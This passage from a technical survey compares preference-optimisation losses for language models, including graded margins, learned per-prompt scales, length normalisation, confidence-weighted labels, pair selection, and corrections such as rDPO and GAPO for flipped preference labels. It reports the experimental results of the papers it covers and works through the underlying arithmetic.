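It is less clear whether the gain depends on judging strength correctly. The researchers tested this by flipping labels at random, most often when two preferences were similarly strong. At the highest noise setting, a comparison between score gaps that differ by 2 points had only a 53% chance of a correct label. Yet random sampling still had a win rate of 59% over DPO, compared with 56% at the lowest noise setting. When the researchers instead flipped all labels with equal probability, win rates fell as noise increased. The labels therefore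 seem to matter, but some of the gain may come from taking margins from other pairs, even when the labels are wrong.

The paper's largest claimed gain is DPO-PoP's 17-point lead over true margins on a dataset of 7,500 preferences. That figure comes from runs with at least four times as many comparisons as preferences, so DPO-PoP had at least four times as many training examples as the other losses. When the numbers of comparisons and preferences were equal, random sampling had a win rate of 57%, below the 60% for true margins. The researchers did check whether extra training explains the advantage on the full dataset, where two epochs of the other losses still fell short of DPO-PoP.

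### A separate scale for each prompt

A margin of 2 asks for the same reward gap on every prompt, however vague the prompt is. Khorasani and colleagues combine margins with their noise level for each prompt, which enters the loss as a scale q in one of two places:

- Advantage-only (AO): −log σ(h/q − m)
- Whole-residual (WR): −log σ((h − m)/q)

Here m is again the human strength from 1 to 3. With q = 1 for every prompt, both losses reduce to DPO with a margin. Under AO, the gap has to exceed q · m, so a noisy prompt demands a larger gap. Under WR, the gap has to exceed m whatever the scale, and q determines how sharply the loss reacts around that point. For a pair rated "much better", the sample weights are:

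| Scale q | Gap needed, AO | Gap needed, WR | Weight at h = 0, AO | Weight at h = 0, WR | Weight at h = 3, AO | Weight at h = 3, WR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.91 | 2.00 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The noisy-reward argument behind ODPO can justify either version. WR is appropriate if "much better" means a fixed difference in quality, and AO is appropriate if it means a difference that is large compared with the noise on that prompt.

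To fit the scale, Khorasani and colleagues divide the training prompts into five groups and train five pilot models with ordinary margins, each on four of the groups. Each pilot then computes h for the pairs in the group it didn't see. A small network takes a compressed representation of the prompt and outputs q. The researchers fit this network by minimising the WR loss on the held-out gaps, plus a penalty for moving q away from 1. They keep q between 0.5 and 2, with a geometric mean of 1 over the training prompts. They then freeze the network and train the final model. After training, the final model runs without the pilots or the scale network.

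A larger q reduces the loss when a held-out gap falls short of its margin, and a smaller q reduces it when the gap exceeds the margin. The network therefore assigns a large scale, and so a low weight, to prompts on which the pilots generalised poorly. DPO's own factor of 1 − ρ tends to give such prompts a high weight.

The limit on the average is important. An earlier version learned the scale together with the model without this limit. Most gaps were still below their margins, so raising q everywhere reduced the loss, and the average scale ended at 1.99, almost the maximum. That version did not clearly improve on a constant scale.

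### When margins determine the scale

Khorasani and colleagues prove when known margins would be enough to determine the scale for one prompt. Without margins, the scale can't be determined, because doubling both q and all the rewards leaves every ratio h/q unchanged. Margins have fixed sizes, so they can determine the scale, but only if they can't be written as differences between ratings of the individual responses.

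Suppose a prompt has three responses, a, b and c, and the margins are 1 for a over b, 1 for b over c and 2 for a over c. Ratings of 2, 1 and 0 reproduce these margins, so one can change the scale q and adjust the rewards to compensate, which leaves q unknown. If the margin for a over c is 1 instead, no set of ratings fits. Adding the WR values (h − m)/q for the first two comparisons and subtracting the third then cancels the reward gaps and leaves −1/q, which reveals q. The theorem states that the scale is determined exactly when no set of ratings reproduces all the margins, so perfectly consistent strength labels give no information about it.

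The theorem hardly applies to these datasets. In HelpSteer3, 22,112 of the 22,756 training prompts have only one pair of responses, and only 12 meet the theorem's condition. No training prompts in HelpSteer2 meet it. The theorem also assumes that the values (h − m)/q are known, but annotators supply only labels. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge this, and their fitted scale depends on sharing information across similar prompts.

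### Length normalisation

In a long response, tiny changes to each token's probability can add up to a large implicit reward. Khorasani and colleagues' full method, ULNM-DPO-WR, therefore divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens before comparing the two responses. It then multiplies β = 0.05 by the median response length of 364.5 tokens, giving about 18.2, so that the reward gap for a typical pair stays at its usual size.

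Response length also affects the fitted scale. Khorasani and colleagues construct two prompts with the same margin, per-token gaps and average response length, but one prompt's responses vary more in length. Fitting with summed log-ratios gives that prompt a larger q, even though its labels are no noisier. With per-token averages, both prompts get a scale of 1.

### Results for Llama 3.1 8B

Khorasani and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer3. A Skywork reward model judged its answers against a DPO model's on separate panels of 400 and 800 prompts. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 judged answers against GPT-4-Turbo's. People supplied the training labels, so neither judge was evaluating models trained on its own grades.

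| Training | Win rate over DPO, 400 prompts (%) | Win rate over DPO, 800 prompts (%) | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | – | 16.39 |
| Margin | 58.13 | 54.75 | 15.72 |
| Margin and scale, AO | 54.50 | 53.31 | 15.80 |
| Margin and scale, WR | 59.38 | 55.81 | 16.98 |
| Margin and length normalisation | 62.00 | 56.56 | 17.83 |
| Margin, scale and length normalisation | 68.00 | 65.31 | 21.62 |
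| SimPO | 61.00 | 58.94 | 15.30 |

The win rates over DPO are tie-adjusted. The full method leads on all three tests. Its answers are about 4% shorter than DPO's on the larger panel, so a preference for long answers can't explain its lead. A weak baseline doesn't explain it either, since DPO won 59.4% of comparisons against the starting model, while the full method won 70.1%.

The margin alone accounts for a modest part of the gain. It raises the win rate to 54.75% on the larger panel but slightly lowers the AlpacaEval result. On the larger panel, adding either the scale (WR) or length normalisation to the margin gains only one or two points, but adding the scale to a model that already has both the margin and length normalisation gains almost nine. When those two models were compared directly, the one with the learned scale won 57.7% (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.0%). The scale and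 length normalisation seem to work much better together than separately. Part of the difference may come from the pilots, because the WR model without length normalisation used a scale from 1B pilots and the full method used one from 8B pilots.

The ablations never remove the margin from the full method, so they can't show whether the method needs the strength labels. SimPO, which normalises for length but uses no strength labels, does better than the length-normalised margin loss on the larger panel but worse on AlpacaEval.

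The margin alone had no measurable effect on the 1B model, with a win rate of 50.6% on the larger panel. The WR scale raised this to 55.9% and the full method to 61.5%. The full method helped at both model sizes, while the margin alone helped at only one.

These results come from a single training seed, and the confidence intervals cover only the choice of test prompts. The full method also needs far more computation, because the five 8B pilots took 1,133 training updates in total, compared with 150 for the final model and 150 for DPO. Khorasani and colleagues didn't compare the methods using the same total amount of computation.

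### Whether strength predicts agreement

A graded loss needs informative strength labels. Khorasani and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer3 by hiding one annotator's rating of a pair and keeping the case only if the remaining annotators all preferred the same response. They then checked whether the hidden rating favored that response too.

| Average strength given by the others | Hidden ratings | Agreement (%) |
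|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35 |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100.00 |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100.00 |

Stronger ratings do predict agreement, but the difference is only 3.65 points, and the 100% agreement in the upper two rows may be a result of filtering. HelpSteer2-Preference allows a spread of at most two points among a pair's three closest ratings. If the HelpSteer3 release applies the same limit, two ratings of 1 ("slightly better") can occur with a −1, but a rating of 2 or 3 can't occur with any negative rating. A hidden annotator could then disagree only when both of the others chose "slightly better", so the filter alone would produce the 100% agreement. A fair test would need the ratings from before filtering.

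Khorasani and colleagues caution that the audit doesn't show that the steps on the scale are equally large. It also can't distinguish a large difference in quality from low noise.

Another experiment gives more direct evidence that the fitted scale doesn't measure disagreement between annotators. The researchers trained a network to predict from the prompt how widely the annotators' ratings would spread, but its predictions barely correlated with the actual spread (0.015). Yet a 1B model trained with a WR scale based on those predictions had a win rate of 54.4% over DPO on the larger panel, close to the 55.9% from the pilot-based scale. The benefit of varying the scale may therefore have little to do with uncertainty.

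### Multiplier or margin

The multiplier has its best results in reward models, where Wang and colleagues found that it outperformed the margin from both starting points. For text generation, score gaps on UltraFeedback worked better as margins than as multipliers after one epoch, but worse after two. In the 70B DPO runs, human ratings worked equally well either way. Khorasani and colleagues didn't test a multiplier. The three experiments are compatible, but they don't establish a single best way to use the strength label.

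They also provide little evidence that adding human strength ratings to DPO, with no other change, improves the text a model writes. The clearest gain from a margin alone is Khorasani and colleagues' result for their 8B model on the HelpSteer3 panels, but it did not carry over to AlpacaEval or to the 1B model. Their full method gained much more, and replacing its human ratings with one constant margin would show how much of that gain depends on them.

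## Confidence weights and pair selection: learning from fewer labels

Strength ratings take more human work than plain preferences, so researchers have also looked for ways to get grades with less of it. Papers in this area often claim data efficiency, which can mean three things. A method may need fewer human labels because a model supplies the rest. It may need fewer training pairs, as ODPO seemed to in its toxicity experiment. Or it may learn more from each response, as InfoNCA and NCA do by comparing four responses per prompt instead of two. A method can save one kind of work without saving another. For example, training only on the pairs with the largest score gaps shortens training but doesn't reduce scoring, because every pair has to be scored first.

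### A small model's confidence as the weight

Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization (CW-PO) saves human labels. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, train a small language model on a few human labels, use it to label the remaining pairs, and then train a larger model on its labels. The small model, or annotator, gives each response a score. The higher-scoring response in a pair counts as preferred, and the annotator's confidence becomes the weight:

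C = 2 · (σ(r_w − r_l) − 0.5) = 2p̂ − 1

The confidence weight C is 0 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as the difference between them grows. It can multiply any pairwise loss. Applying it to DPO gives CW-DPO, whose loss is −C · log σ(h).

GDPO puts CW-DPO's factor inside the sigmoid, so the two methods start with the same sample weights. During training, CW-DPO's weight for a near tie shrinks at the same rate as DPO's and always stays below it, whereas GDPO's weight can exceed DPO's.

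Afzali and colleagues trained models of 1.3 to 14 billion parameters using smaller models as annotators: OPT with 125 million parameters and Qwen2.5 with 500 million. In most runs, the annotator learned from human labels on 30% of the pairs, and the larger model trained only on the other 70%. For the combined Anthropic Harmless and Helpful data, the 30% is about 21,000 human labels. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which a reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the answer from a model that had only supervised fine-tuning.

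| Larger model | Data | DPO, all human labels | Annotator's labels, no weights | Annotator's labels, most confident 30% | CW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Harmless | 69.2 | 67.4 | 72.3 | 72.9 |
| OPT-1.3B | Helpful | 70.2 | 66.8 | 70.1 | 72.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | Both | 71.9 | 65.9 | 67.7 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless | 65.7 | 66.9 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Helpful | 58.5 | 52.3 | 58.7 | 70.8 |
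| Qwen2.5-7B | Both | 72.7 | 63.2 | 71.3 | 75.2 |

CW-DPO beats DPO with all the human labels in five of the six rows, and also on Reddit summaries, by 5.3 points for the OPT model and 1.0 for the Qwen model. The paper's main claim, that 20% of the labels are enough, depends on a much smaller difference, 70.3% against 69.7%. These are single runs, and results for the same model usually varied by 1 to 5 points between different parts of the test set.

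The annotator's labels work surprisingly well, given that they match the human labels on only about 65% of pairs. Some human labels contain little information. For instance, one person had to choose between two replies that both read "You're welcome". The test may also favour the annotator's labels over those of individual people, because an annotator trained on thousands of labels learns average preferences, as the judging reward model presumably did.

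The methods may also have faced different opponents, because each method's starting model was fine-tuned on the responses that its own labels marked as preferred. A weaker starting model would be easier to beat. A direct comparison avoids this problem. On more than half of the prompts in each of the four datasets, the reward model scored the response from the CW-DPO version of Qwen2.5-7B higher than the response from the version trained on human labels.

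### How much the confidence weight adds

Afzali and colleagues mainly compare CW-DPO with WS-DPO, an earlier method that also trains on a small model's labels but doesn't weight them. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting, because the two methods also train their annotators differently. WS-DPO's annotators agreed with human labels on 54.9% of pairs on average, and CW-DPO's on 64.8%.

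The unweighted column in the table is a better baseline because it uses CW-PO's own annotator. Against it, weighting adds 4 to 6 points for OPT-1.3B and 5 to 19 points for Qwen2.5-7B. But these gains may be overstated because the unweighted runs seem to come from a batch with generally lower scores. For Qwen2.5-7B on the combined data, DPO with human labels scores 61.8% in that batch and 71.1% in the main experiments, even though the setup appears to be the same. For OPT-1.3B, the figures are 64.4% and 71.5%, and CW-DPO's 69.9% lies between them.

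Comparisons within the batch are safer. Keeping only the most confident 30% of pairs beat using all of them in all six rows, by 1.8 to 8.1 points. The annotator's confidence is therefore informative, even if the exact benefit of CW-DPO's weights is uncertain. The comparison also disadvantages selection, because every run lasted five epochs, which meant fewer training steps on the smaller datasets.

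The annotator soon stops improving as it gets more human labels. The OPT annotator's accuracy rose from 60.4% with 10% of the labels to 64.8% with 30%, then stayed at about 65% with 50%. A 7B annotator was only three points more accurate than the 0.5B one.

The annotator became unreliable when the larger model wrote new responses during training. Online CW-DPO scored 55.1% on the Anthropic data, compared with 85.3% for online DPO with a separate reward model. The annotator and that reward model each had about half a billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the failure. Afzali and colleagues attribute it to the difference between the new responses and the fixed pairs the annotator had trained on.

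### What unequal weights cost

Giving some pairs less weight throws away part of the data. Suppose that each of n pairs provides an independent estimate of the best update, and that all the estimates have the same variance v. Their weighted average has variance v · Σw² / (Σw)², while a plain average of m pairs has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

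If half of n pairs have weight 1 and the other half have weight 0.2, then Σw = 0.6n and Σw² = 0.52n. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is 0.36n²/0.52n, or about 0.69n, so the unequal weights reduce precision as much as losing 31% of the pairs would. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the effective sample size.

Down-weighting pairs can help when they are noisier than the rest. If half of the estimates have k times the variance of the others, giving them a weight of 0.2 makes the average more precise than equal weighting only when k is above 2, and dropping them does so only when k is above 3. The best weight is 1/k, so 0.2 is right for pairs with five times the variance.

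Doubtful labels also weaken the signal. A label that is correct with probability p̂ moves the update in the right direction with probability p̂ and in the wrong direction otherwise, so its average contribution is 2p̂ − 1. If the noise is otherwise equal, the signal-to-noise ratio is highest when each weight is proportional to 2p̂ − 1, which is CW-PO's formula. Suppose half the labels are certainly right and the others are right 60% of the time. With equal weights, n such labels are as informative as 0.36n perfect ones. Dropping the doubtful half raises this to 0.50n, and keeping it at a weight of 0.2 gives 0.52n, so dropping the doubtful labels provides most of the benefit in this case.

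An experiment with other weight formulas suggests that favoring confident pairs more strongly can improve results despite reducing the effective sample size. Afzali and colleagues tried p̂ itself as the weight, which gives the most doubtful pair half the weight of a certain one. If confidence were spread evenly over its range, the effective sample size would be 0.96n with this formula and 0.75n with CW-PO's. The Qwen models nevertheless had a lower average score with p̂ as the weight (69.4%) than with CW-PO's formula (72.7%).

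These calculations assume that confidence is calibrated and does not depend on the kind of prompt. If an annotator is usually unsure about medical questions, for example, confidence weights also reduce how much the model learns about medicine.

### GFRIEND: many judgements from one label

Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GFRIEND*, try to get more from each label. They train a language model to judge which of two answers is better. For every labelled pair of answers, the model writes several judgements with its reasoning, and the label shows which are correct. DPO then trains the model to prefer each correct judgement to each incorrect one. If two of five judgements are correct, one label yields six training pairs, although these pairs overlap and so provide less information than six separate labels.

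Each judgement also gets a grade based on its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to the model that wrote it. Correct judgements get a grade g⁺ of 2 if the model wrote them confidently (with low perplexity) and 1 otherwise. Incorrect ones get a grade g⁻ of −2 or −1 in the same way. The weight on the DPO loss is

w = log(1 + exp(α · |g⁺ − g⁻|))

Here α, which isn't the score temperature, controls how quickly the weight grows with the grade gap. With α = 1, grade gaps of 2, 3 and 4 have weights of 2.1, 3.0 and 4.0. The largest weight goes to a confident correct judgement paired with a confident mistake. So the grade gap measures how confidently the model wrote the two judgements, not how much better one of them is.

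Zhao and colleagues trained GFRIEND on 3,000 preference pairs using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and report 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench, about the same as GPT-4o's 80.1%. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same number of pairs reached 61.2%. On a medical dataset, also with 3,000 training pairs, GFRIEND scored 83.0%, GPT-4o 81.0% and the reward model 68.0%. But the reward model was right only 46.7% of the time on UltraFeedback and 44.2% on a safety dataset, which is worse than guessing, so it is a poor baseline.

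In an ablation, replacing the weighted loss with standard DPO lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 66.2%. It is hard to see how the weight alone could have such a large effect, since the largest weight is less than twice the smallest for any value of α. If all four combinations of grades were equally common, the effective sample size at α = 1 would be 0.95n, so training would be close to unweighted DPO. Zhao and colleagues also mention comparing fixed weights with no weights, but give no figures.

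### Selecting pairs by score gap

Selecting pairs by score gap is the extreme form of weighting, in which pairs with a gap above a cut-off get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that whether selection helps depends on the data, since it helped DPO on noisy Reddit votes but not on GPT-4's scores for UltraFeedback.

Researchers disagree about which pairs to keep. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) argues that pairs with a large implicit reward gap provide a cleaner gradient signal. But DPO's sample weight, 1 − ρ, shrinks as that gap grows, so these pairs can still produce small updates. *HPS* (2025) concentrates on the hardest rejected responses, whose rewards are closest to the preferred response's. This makes sense if a small difference is real and important, such as one dangerous sentence in an otherwise good answer, but it also trains the model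 on the least reliable labels.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that two common rules can conflict. One keeps pairs with a large score gap, and the other keeps pairs with a small implicit reward gap, which the model has not yet learned to separate. The same pair can meet one rule and fail the other. Their own rule ranks pairs by

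|r_w − r_l| − |h|

This is the distance between the model's current gap and the target gap, used here to choose pairs. Without the absolute value signs, it is the sample weight of RPO with the squared distance.

Taking the absolute value of h helps the rule avoid pairs that the reward model has scored wrongly. In one example, a reward model rated an incorrect answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the language model's implicit rewards favoured the correct one by 5.5. The absolute value lowers this pair's score from 11.7, which would rank very high, to 0.7, which is below the dataset's average of 1.3. The rule therefore skips pairs on which the two models strongly disagree, including those in which the language model is wrong and has most to learn. When Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B models on 40% of the pairs, their rule chose better subsets than either gap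 alone.

*Less is More* (2025) also finds that score gaps and implicit reward gaps are only weakly correlated. Its method gives a pair low priority if the gap from any one source is small. Implicit gaps from 1B and 3B models agreed closely, so a small model could select pairs for a larger one.

When there are many candidate responses, *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) recommends rejecting one whose reward is two standard deviations below the prompt's average, not necessarily the worst. With only four responses, even the worst is usually above that point. In the shared example, the point is 1.9, while D scored 3. The advice therefore matters mainly to developers who sample dozens of responses per prompt.

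### The quality of the preferred response

A large score gap often means that the preferred response is very good, so an experiment that selects large gaps may really be selecting good responses. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the preferred response's quality. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that has had only supervised fine-tuning, and used a reward model to score several responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. From these they built datasets that differ in either the quality of the preferred response or the size of the gap. The table compares the results on AlpacaEval 2.

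| What differs | Average score of preferred response | Average score gap | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, with large gaps | −2.98 against −5.15 | 3.54 against 3.45 | 33.0 against 24.3 |
| Quality, with small gaps | −3.56 against −6.59 | 1.34 against 1.49 | 28.4 against 21.3 |
| Gap, same preferred responses | −2.98 | 3.54 against 1.92 | 33.0 against 31.6 |
| Gap, same preferred responses | −3.56 | 4.51 against 1.34 | 29.2 against 28.4 |

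Raising the quality of the preferred responses by two to three points added 7 to 9 percentage points to the win rate. Widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses by a similar amount added about one percentage point. The quality of the preferred responses also had the larger effect on IFEval, which needs no judge model. With large gaps, better preferred responses raised IFEval accuracy from 73.8% to 76.9%, while in the third comparison a wider gap raised it only from 76.5% to 76.9%. Each result is an average of three runs.

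These findings show a weakness in weights that depend only on the score gap. In the shared example, A–C (9 and 6) and C–D (6 and 3) both have a gap of 3, so MMPO, GDPO and ODPO with a proportional margin treat them alike at the first step. Pan and colleagues' experiments suggest that A–C is the better training pair, because its preferred response is much better than C–D's.

Their theory shows how the two kinds of response affect the final model. If preferred and rejected responses come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

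π_DPO(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · (π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x))^(1/β)

With β = 1 and rejected responses drawn from the reference policy, this reduces to π_w, so DPO imitates the preferred responses. Pan and colleagues also consider training with fixed preferred responses and new rejected ones generated by the current model. The average gradient of log π_θ over the model's own samples is zero because its probabilities sum to one. When β is small and DPO's weight stays near 0.5, the rejected responses therefore contribute almost nothing to the average gradient, and training is close to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. In their test on UltraFeedback, the online method had a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain fine-tuning.

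### When two weak responses are enough

Pan and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than its preferred responses. Their formula allows this, however, when β is below 1, so DPO can exaggerate a difference far beyond anything in the data. Suppose that responses differ only in whether they include a worked example, and that one appears in 40% of preferred responses, 20% of rejected responses and 20% of the reference policy's responses. With β = 1, the trained model would include one 40% of the time. With β = 0.1, the formula raises the ratio of preferred to rejected frequencies to the tenth power, and the model would include one 99.98% of the time.

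In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) show experimentally that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when neither is better than what it already writes. In their simplest test, a Llama model initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs where three headings were preferred to two raised the average to 81.1, and reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1.

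They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on pairs in which Qwen2.5-3B wrote every preferred response and Qwen2.5-1.5B every rejected one. The model's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 57.5 for Qwen2.5-3B itself. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which has responses from much stronger models and scores from GPT-4o, gave 63.0. No person or judge model labelled the new pairs, so this method needs even fewer labels than CW-PO.

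Geng and colleagues also tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the average score gap rose to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Training a model to prefer a 72B model's responses over a 32B or 14B model's made it worse. The likelihood of both the preferred and rejected responses fell in those runs, and Geng and colleagues suspect the model was learning to avoid rejected responses that were good.

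Both teams trained the same starting model, and their findings agree more than their conclusions do. In both studies, widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses eventually stopped helping much. Geng and colleagues also found that the quality of the preferred responses matters when they are much worse than the model's own. Training on pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B Qwen models raised the average score only to 59.3. Many of the low-quality preferred responses that Pan and colleagues used may also have been worse than the starting model's own, since UltraFeedback contains answers from 2023 models.

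Geng and colleagues found little further gain from better preferred responses once those responses matched the trained model. In another experiment by Pan and colleagues, moving from the second-best to the best preferred responses raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 30.9% to 36.5%, but four other benchmarks rose by only 0.4 to 1.1 points. The results may therefore differ partly because of what AlpacaEval rewards.

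The results on weak pairs concern the average gap in a dataset, so they don't show that individual pairs with larger gaps deserve more weight. When GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen pairs, it disagreed with about a fifth of the labels, but training on its labels gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the original labels. When the two sources differed consistently, correcting individual pairs brought no overall benefit.

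## Sample weights when some labels are wrong

Weighting pairs by grade can reduce the influence of flipped labels, but only if labels are flipped more often in low-graded pairs than in high-graded ones. Suppose half of a dataset consists of near ties, with 40% of labels flipped, and the other half consists of clear pairs, with 5% flipped. With equal weights, flipped pairs have 22.5% of the total weight. Giving near ties a weight of 0.2 and clear pairs a weight of 1 cuts that share to (0.2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.05) / (0.2 + 1) = 10.8%.

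If every pair has a 20% chance of a flip, the flipped share stays at 20% whatever the weights. Weights of 0.2 and 1 would then only reduce precision, by as much as discarding 31% of the pairs. These weights do harm if the judge makes most of its mistakes on pairs it grades as clear, perhaps because it gives long answers very high scores. Swapping the two flip rates in the first example raises the flipped share from 22.5% to 34.2%.

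Even in the favourable case, these shares overstate the benefit, because flipping the label of a nearly tied pair does little damage. If each pair counts in proportion to its weight times its score gap, with gaps of 1 and 6 as in the shared example, weighting by grade reduces the flipped share only from 10% to 6.1%.

### Random and structured flips

Random label flips weaken what a model learns, while structured flips can reverse it. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive this from the minimum of the DPO loss. If a share q of the labels for two responses would favour the first, the minimum is at h = log(q / (1 − q)).

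Suppose people prefer the first response 95% of the time, so the target for h is 2.94. If 20% of labels flip at random, q falls to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77 and the target falls to 1.21. The model still learns to prefer the first response, but less strongly. Random flips can't change the sign of h as long as fewer than half of the labels flip.

Now suppose the flips depend on length, and 60% of labels flip when the better response is longer. For those pairs, q is 0.41 and the target is −0.36. The trained model ranks the worse response higher, and more data of the same kind reinforces this error.

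The same analysis shows a limit of grade weights. If labels for the first response have weight w₁ and labels for the second have weight w₂, the target becomes

h = log(q / (1 − q)) + log(w₁ / w₂)

A multiplier that depends only on the size of the score gap is the same for both labels, so the second term is zero and the target stays at 1.21. Such a multiplier helps only because one model has to fit all the pairs, and reducing the weight of noisy pairs gives the others more influence. To restore the target of 2.94, labels that favor the first response would need about 5.7 times the weight of labels that favor the second. Grades can provide some of this difference in weight if a judge's wrong verdicts tend to have smaller score gaps than its correct verdicts on the same kind of pair.

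### A strong grade on a wrong label

A flipped label with a high grade can do more harm in a graded loss than in DPO. Suppose a judge swaps the scores of A and D in the shared example, so that D appears to win by six points. At the first step, DPO gives this pair the same weight as a correctly labelled near tie. GDPO and MMPO give it 4.6 times the weight of the near tie, and ODPO gives it 1.5 times.

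The losses then behave differently as the model fits the wrong label. When h reaches 2 in the wrong direction, DPO's weight has fallen to 0.12, while ODPO's is still 0.50. MMPO stops increasing h at that point, which limits the damage. RPO with the squared distance is more vulnerable if the model has already learned from other pairs that A is better. With h = −2 for the flipped label, its weight is 4, compared with 0.88 for DPO.

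DPO also amplifies flipped labels, though more mildly. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped and the model has learned the true preferences, with h = 2 on correctly labelled pairs and h = −2 on flipped ones. DPO then gives each correct pair a weight of 0.12 and each flipped pair a weight of 0.88, so the flipped pairs get 65% of the total weight. A graded multiplier scales these weights but doesn't remove them.

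### Robust DPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the DPO loss for a known flip rate ε. Their loss, robust DPO (rDPO), is

L = [−(1 − ε) · log σ(h) + ε · log σ(−h)] / (1 − 2ε)

rDPO subtracts the loss for the reverse of the observed label, whereas cDPO adds it. When the rDPO loss is averaged over random flips, the loss for the true label has a factor of (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, and the loss for the wrong label has a factor of −ε(1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε) = 0. Dividing by 1 − 2ε then leaves exactly the DPO loss on clean labels.

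The sample weight simplifies to

(1 − ρ) + ε / (1 − 2ε)

rDPO adds the same constant to the DPO weight of every pair, whereas cDPO subtracts ε. At ε = 0.2, the constant is 0.33. A correctly labelled pair at h = 2 then gets a weight of 0.45 and a flipped pair at h = −2 gets 1.21, so each flip does more harm than under DPO. The correction still works because correct labels outnumber flips. The average push is 0.8 × 0.45 − 0.2 × 1.21 = 0.12, the same as DPO would apply with clean labels.

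This cancellation requires many similar pairs, and it makes the estimate noisier. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error is at most on the order of √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. Keeping this bound constant takes 2.8 times as much data at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as much at 40%, than with no flipped labels. The proof assumes a simple form of model and responses that cover the relevant features well. For a pair that occurs only once, the rDPO loss has no lower limit, because the added constant keeps the loss falling however large h becomes.

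rDPO also uses one flip rate for the whole dataset, which developers have to estimate or tune on held-out data. In the first example, with an average rate of 22.5%, it would add 0.41 to the weight of every pair. Exact corrections for the two groups would add 2.0 for near ties and 0.06 for clear pairs. An unbiased correction therefore pushes hardest on the least reliable labels, while grade weights push least on them. Grade weights accept some bias in return for less noise.

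The formulas also suggest that cDPO is a poor remedy for random flips. In the earlier example, flips have already lowered the target for h from 2.94 to 1.21. Softening the labels with p̂ = 0.8 lowers it again, to 0.67, whereas rDPO restores it to 2.94. Consistent with this, Qu and colleagues found that rDPO did better than DPO and cDPO did worse than DPO at every flip rate they tested. But Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *PORT* that with 30% of labels flipped, cDPO also beat DPO, though by less than rDPO did.

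Another approach, Dr.DPO from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), uses distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares a model for unfavourable data distributions near the observed one. The paper also tests noise in the supervised fine-tuning data, which preference weights cannot remove. Adding poor responses to that data, while leaving the preference pairs unchanged, lowered the reward that DPO achieved for a given KL divergence from the reference policy, but the difference disappeared once the divergence exceeded 10.

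### GAPO: testing how fragile a preference is

Three methods from 2026 infer a weight for each pair without grades or a known flip rate. *Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) proposes Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization (GAPO), which measures how easily a small change to the model weakens each preference.

For each pair, GAPO computes the margin M, which is the average log-probability per token of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. As in SimPO, there is no reference policy. It then finds the small change to the model's parameters that would most reduce the average margin of the batch, applies it temporarily and computes each margin again. The drop in a pair's margin is its Anchor Gap, Γ. With a fixed margin m, the sample weight is

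β · σ(m − β · Γ)

With β = 2 and m = 0.5, a pair whose margin drops by 0.1 has a weight of 1.15, and one whose margin drops by 1 has a weight of 0.36.

The link between fragility and wrong labels is indirect. For small changes, Γ is roughly proportional to the size of the pair's gradient times its alignment with the batch's average gradient. A flipped pair that opposed the rest of the batch would have a negative Γ and so receive more weight. In a trained model, however, 99.4% of pairs were aligned with their batch to some degree. The ranking by Γ was also close to a ranking by gradient size alone (a correlation of 0.91), so flipped pairs must be identifiable mostly by their large gradients.

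Cho and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data with two kinds of artificially flipped labels. One kind was flipped at random, and the other was flipped to favour shorter answers. The table gives the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly.

| Share flipped | DPO, random flips | Dr.DPO, random flips | GAPO, random flips | DPO, length-dependent flips | Dr.DPO, length-dependent flips | GAPO, length-dependent flips |
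|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
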